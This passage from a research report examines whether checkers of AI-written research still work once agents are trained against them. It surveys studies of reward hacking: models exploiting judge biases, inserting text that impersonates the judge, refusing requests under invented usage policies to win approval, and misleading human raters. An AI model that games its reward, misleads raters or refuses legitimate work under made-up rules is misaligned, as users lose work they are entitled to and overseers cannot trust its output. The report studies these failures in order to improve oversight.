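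A random sample of AI-written memoranda from ordinary legal work would be better evidence, if it included the contested questions. Several lawyers would grade each layer separately, without seeing one another's grades, and then exchange reasons. A disagreement that ended when one of them pointed out a missed amendment came from a checkable error, while one that remained after they had read the same authorities came from interpretation or values. The proportion of each kind might differ greatly between tax advice and constitutional law, for example.

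A randomised trial could test the safeguards. Lawyers would review memoranda with errors planted in each layer, and some would also receive a citator or an opposing brief. If the opposing brief helped them find errors that the citator missed, firms would have a reason to pay for one before acting on advice not filed with a court.

For contested questions, researchers could ask agents how likely a court is to accept each argument and compare the forecasts with later rulings. This would test how well an agent estimates legal uncertainty, and nobody would have to decide which argument was better. The rulings would be an unusual sample, though, because parties often settle and the disputes that reach judgment may be harder to predict.

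## Whether a check still works once systems are trained to pass it

The recall and precision figures for the checkers described so far come from fixed sets of papers. If a developer uses a checker's score to train the agent that writes the papers, the papers will change, and the checker may stop catching errors it used to catch. An agent that only receives a review may just add caveats, but training changes what the model tends to write.

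### How a score becomes a reward

In mathematics and programming, developers can train a model by comparing its answers with an answer key or running its code against tests. A research plan or policy paper has no answer key, so a person or a second model has to judge each draft. The resulting score is the reward, the number that training is designed to increase. In one common method, the model writes several drafts for the same task, and training makes drafts like the above-average ones more likely. If four drafts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so training shifts the model towards drafts like the first and away from drafts like the last, regardless of why the first scored high.

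A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a task, and the reward is the weighted share of them that the judge considers met. Suppose a rubric for the study of the training scheme gives three points for naming a comparison group, two for reporting uncertainty and one for discussing other explanations. A draft that meets the first two criteria earns a reward of 5/6, or about 0.83. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a model that writes research reports, argues that concrete criteria like these reduce the influence of a judge's biases. But the flawed study with the dip could earn all six points, because none of the criteria require the comparison group to be suitable.

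Developers have also trained models on scores for whole papers. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes CycleResearcher, a system in which one model imitates human reviewers' scores and another learns to write manuscripts that score well.

Training can reduce the value of a judge's approval. In an invented example, an agent writes 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are correct. The judge passes 90 per cent of the correct drafts and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. The agent then learns to get 40 per cent of its wrong drafts past the judge, but writes no more correct drafts than before.

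| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts that pass | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Wrong drafts that pass | 90 of 900 | 360 of 900 |
| Share of passing drafts that are correct | 50% | 20% |

The overall pass rate rises from 18 to 45 per cent, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the training was going well. Researchers call this reward hacking. Training might also produce more correct drafts, but with wrong drafts passing 40 per cent of the time, about 31 per cent of all drafts would have to be correct for half of the passing drafts to be correct again.

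### Errors that a model can learn to cause

In *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that the damage a judge's errors do to training depends more on the kind of error than on how often errors occur. Most of the studies used tasks with known answers, so researchers could compare the reward with the correct answers.

An error is random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and on nothing else about the question or the response. Random errors mostly slow learning, and the amount of useful signal left is:

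*J* = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

The judge in the example starts with a *J* of 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. In theory, learning slows as *J* falls, stops at zero and reverses below zero. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of mathematics questions, which left a *J* of 0.2. The model still improved from about 5 to 72 per cent on a standard test, compared with 76 per cent when all the rewards were right. Another model collapsed with only 30 per cent reversed. If the amount of training is fixed, random errors can also lower the final accuracy.

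A model can learn to cause a checker's errors when they depend on a feature of its answer, but not when they are random. When a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", accuracy was 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a sound checker. When the checker wrongly rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent. In another experiment, a judge tended to approve phrases that sounded like the start of reasoning, and 94 per cent of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:" with no answer.

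Such an error does this much harm only if the model finds it during training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gupta and Joshi planted eight biases in judges. They report that models learned to exploit six, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never found the other two.

The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, few used large models, and most used mathematical tasks. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers for agents that carry out long projects. The mechanism should carry over to research, since training favours whatever scores well in any field, but the effects may differ in speed and size. A collapse would be harder to notice in economics, where nobody has an answer key to compare with the rising reward.

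Training could reward premise errors without anyone intending it. A paper that reports only one year of earnings before a job-training scheme gives a judge less to object to than a paper that includes the earlier year and shows the dip. If the judge gives the first paper a higher score, training an AI system on those scores will favour leaving the earlier year out. This is conjecture, but all eleven of Litvak's AI reviewers missed the same seven deletions, so omission is a plausible way to get past a judge.

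### Plans and answers trained against rubrics

When a model learns from a rubric, the judge may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may reward the wrong things. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two problems by training a small model on medical and science questions with judges of different quality. Three leading models from different companies then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. The table shows the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected.

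| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The most common mistake was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistakes occurred in nearly the same proportions. A better judge therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

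A better judge also can't fix a flawed rubric. Even when a model was trained with the strong judge, AI judges using the rubric rated the trained model's answers higher, while AI judges assessing overall quality without it rated the original model's answers higher. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, because the rubrics mostly rewarded including information. Since all the judges were AI models, the result does not show that doctors or scientists would agree with them.

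The strongest evidence that rubrics can improve research plans comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* by Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025). They used language models to extract research goals and rubrics from published papers, then trained a model to write plans of up to 750 words. A frozen copy of the original model judged the plans. For 100 goals, 25 machine-learning experts then compared plans from the original model with plans from the trained one.

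The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70 per cent of comparisons and usually considered it sounder. But they found it more feasible in only 36 per cent of comparisons and clearer to carry out in 44 per cent. They expected it to lead to better results in 73 per cent, but nobody carried out the plans.

Scores from the judge used in training kept rising throughout. After about step 120, they began to diverge from the scores of a stronger model not used in training, and the plans started to fill up with superfluous detail. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100, though the judge's scores alone would have given them no reason to stop there.

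Better rubric design removes some shortcuts. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, point out that if the question and the rubric come from the same part of a paper, a model can earn reward by paraphrasing the question. They take the question from the paper's aims and background, and the criteria from its methods and experiments. This reduced leakage of criteria into questions to 3.7 per cent, compared with 12 to 34 per cent in existing datasets. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a fixed template earns less reward. Neither method adds criteria that the original rubric lacked.

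A judge that reasons before it scores is harder to fool with crude tricks, but a model may find subtler ones. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small models against such judges and found that the models also scored very well with a stronger judge. The models had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and declare the refusal appropriate. The same trick fooled the judge in a popular creative-writing benchmark, which ranked one small model above much more capable ones. A high score does not prove that the work is good, even if the judge took no part in training.

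### Training on human approval

People can make the same mistakes as AI judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), an early experiment, found that training on human feedback raised people's approval of a model's answers but did not necessarily make the answers more correct. After the training, people accepted wrong answers more often, and did so confidently. A reward without the same flaws produced a model that misled people far less often and was also more accurate, so the fault was in the reward rather than in training itself.

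Those models are now old, and the newer evidence is less direct. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that when users stated false beliefs, models trained to sound warm agreed more often than the original models did, which raised their error rate by 11 percentage points. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which people trusted agreeable models more and considered them less biased. So if the minister already believes that the training scheme works, a reward based on the minister's approval could favour a study that agrees.

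AI judges have a related weakness. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models yielded more often to objections that contained more reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was correct. These newer studies make it plausible that training a research agent on human approval would produce more persuasive mistakes, but none of them trained one, so they don't measure the effect.

### Two models argue before a judge

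Human judges might do better if an opponent pointed out what a persuasive answer hides. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people checking an AI system they knew was usually right, and concludes that giving them useful help is not trivial.

In a debate, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers. They reply to each other for a fixed number of rounds, and then a judge who knows less about the subject chooses an answer. Debate relies on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. If the honest debater can point to the false step, the judge only has to check that step.

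Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people across several conditions. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Some participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. Others instead questioned a single AI adviser that defended one of the statements, sometimes the false one.

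| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement with debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the participants started below 50 per cent, so guessing alone would have raised their accuracy to about 50. After the debate, 53 of 92 answers were correct, and 92 people guessing would do at least that well about 9 per cent of the time. When the team's analysis included people who had read a debate before discussing it in a group, accuracy after the debate was 61 per cent. Only about a quarter of judgements were made with at least 85 per cent confidence, and 75 per cent of those were right.

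*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which debate improved human judges' accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while a single adviser reduced it by 1.3 per cent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) suggests a reason, noting that many errors in earlier experiments with a human judge and one adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

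The results are mixed when the judge is also a model. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though the drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

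Debate can also supply the reward during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic attacking each solution. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

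Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge, and by 60 per cent of the way through training it did so almost every time. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the real answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap:

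(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The stability is more useful than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. Achieving that stability required careful limits, though. In early trials with no word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, and with a weaker judge it invented quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues consider it an open question whether the benefit extends to fields without checkable answers.

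### One false step in a long argument

An honest debater may know that a conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake in the argument for it. Suppose one of an argument's 200 steps is false, and the judge has time to check ten. If the opponent identifies the false step, the judge can check it. Otherwise, a judge who picks ten steps at random has a 5 per cent chance of including the false one. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments, and some have proposed more elaborate forms of debate to reduce it.

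The experiment with 507 people did not test this objection, because each debater had only three turns of up to 100 words. Even when the opponent finds the false step, the judge may check it wrongly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore bases its guarantees on two separate rates: how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly.

Debaters can also share a false premise. In the experiment, one of the two statements was always true, but in real research both can be false. Two models debating whether the training scheme raised earnings by 4,000 or by 3,000 might both use the year before entry as the baseline, and the judge would never hear about the dip. This is more likely if both debaters are copies of the same model, though even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

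### Better research or better-looking research

Stronger checkers may still improve the research itself. With the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model was still improving on an independent benchmark when training ended, whereas with the weak judge it peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparison in which judges with at least 92 per cent accuracy improved a model and judges with at most 81 per cent made it worse. A modest amount of outside verification can also help. In one study of models that otherwise graded themselves, obtaining correct answers for a well-chosen 20 per cent of the problems prevented collapse.

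Economists could similarly reward agents for the parts of a study that a computer can check. An agent would probably make fewer mistakes in its code, tables and methods section if it were rewarded when the code runs, the tables match the output, and another agent can rebuild the analysis from the methods section.

Successfully training systems to pass a checker would make the checker less informative. Suppose a batch of papers contains 100 serious errors, and training removes the 60 that the checker can detect but leaves the 40 that it can't. The papers are much better, but a clean report is now almost no help in judging whether a particular paper is sound.

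Checking whether training has improved an agent's research, or only made it look better, requires answers that played no part in training. Governments sometimes assign places in a programme by lottery to measure its effect, and researchers could collect 100 such evaluations before anyone published the results. They would give both the trained agent and its version from before training the ordinary records for each programme, but not the lottery data, and ask them to estimate the effect. An estimate would count as correct if it fell within a preset margin of the lottery result. The table shows two possible outcomes with invented numbers.

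| | Before training | After training, if the research is better | After training, if it only looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the checker | 60 | 85 | 85 |
| Estimates close to the lottery result | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

The checker's score is the same in both cases, and only the lottery results distinguish them. A second AI judge could not adequately replace the lotteries, because the models trained by Liu and colleagues also fooled judges that had no part in their training. But the lotteries would not show whether the agent had studied the wrong outcome. To check that, specialists would need to compare each paper with the client's brief without knowing which version of the agent wrote it.

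The developer should run this test only once, after training has finished, as Goel and colleagues did with their panel of experts. If the developer used the lottery results to choose between versions of the agent, those results would become part of the training, and the next test would need new results.
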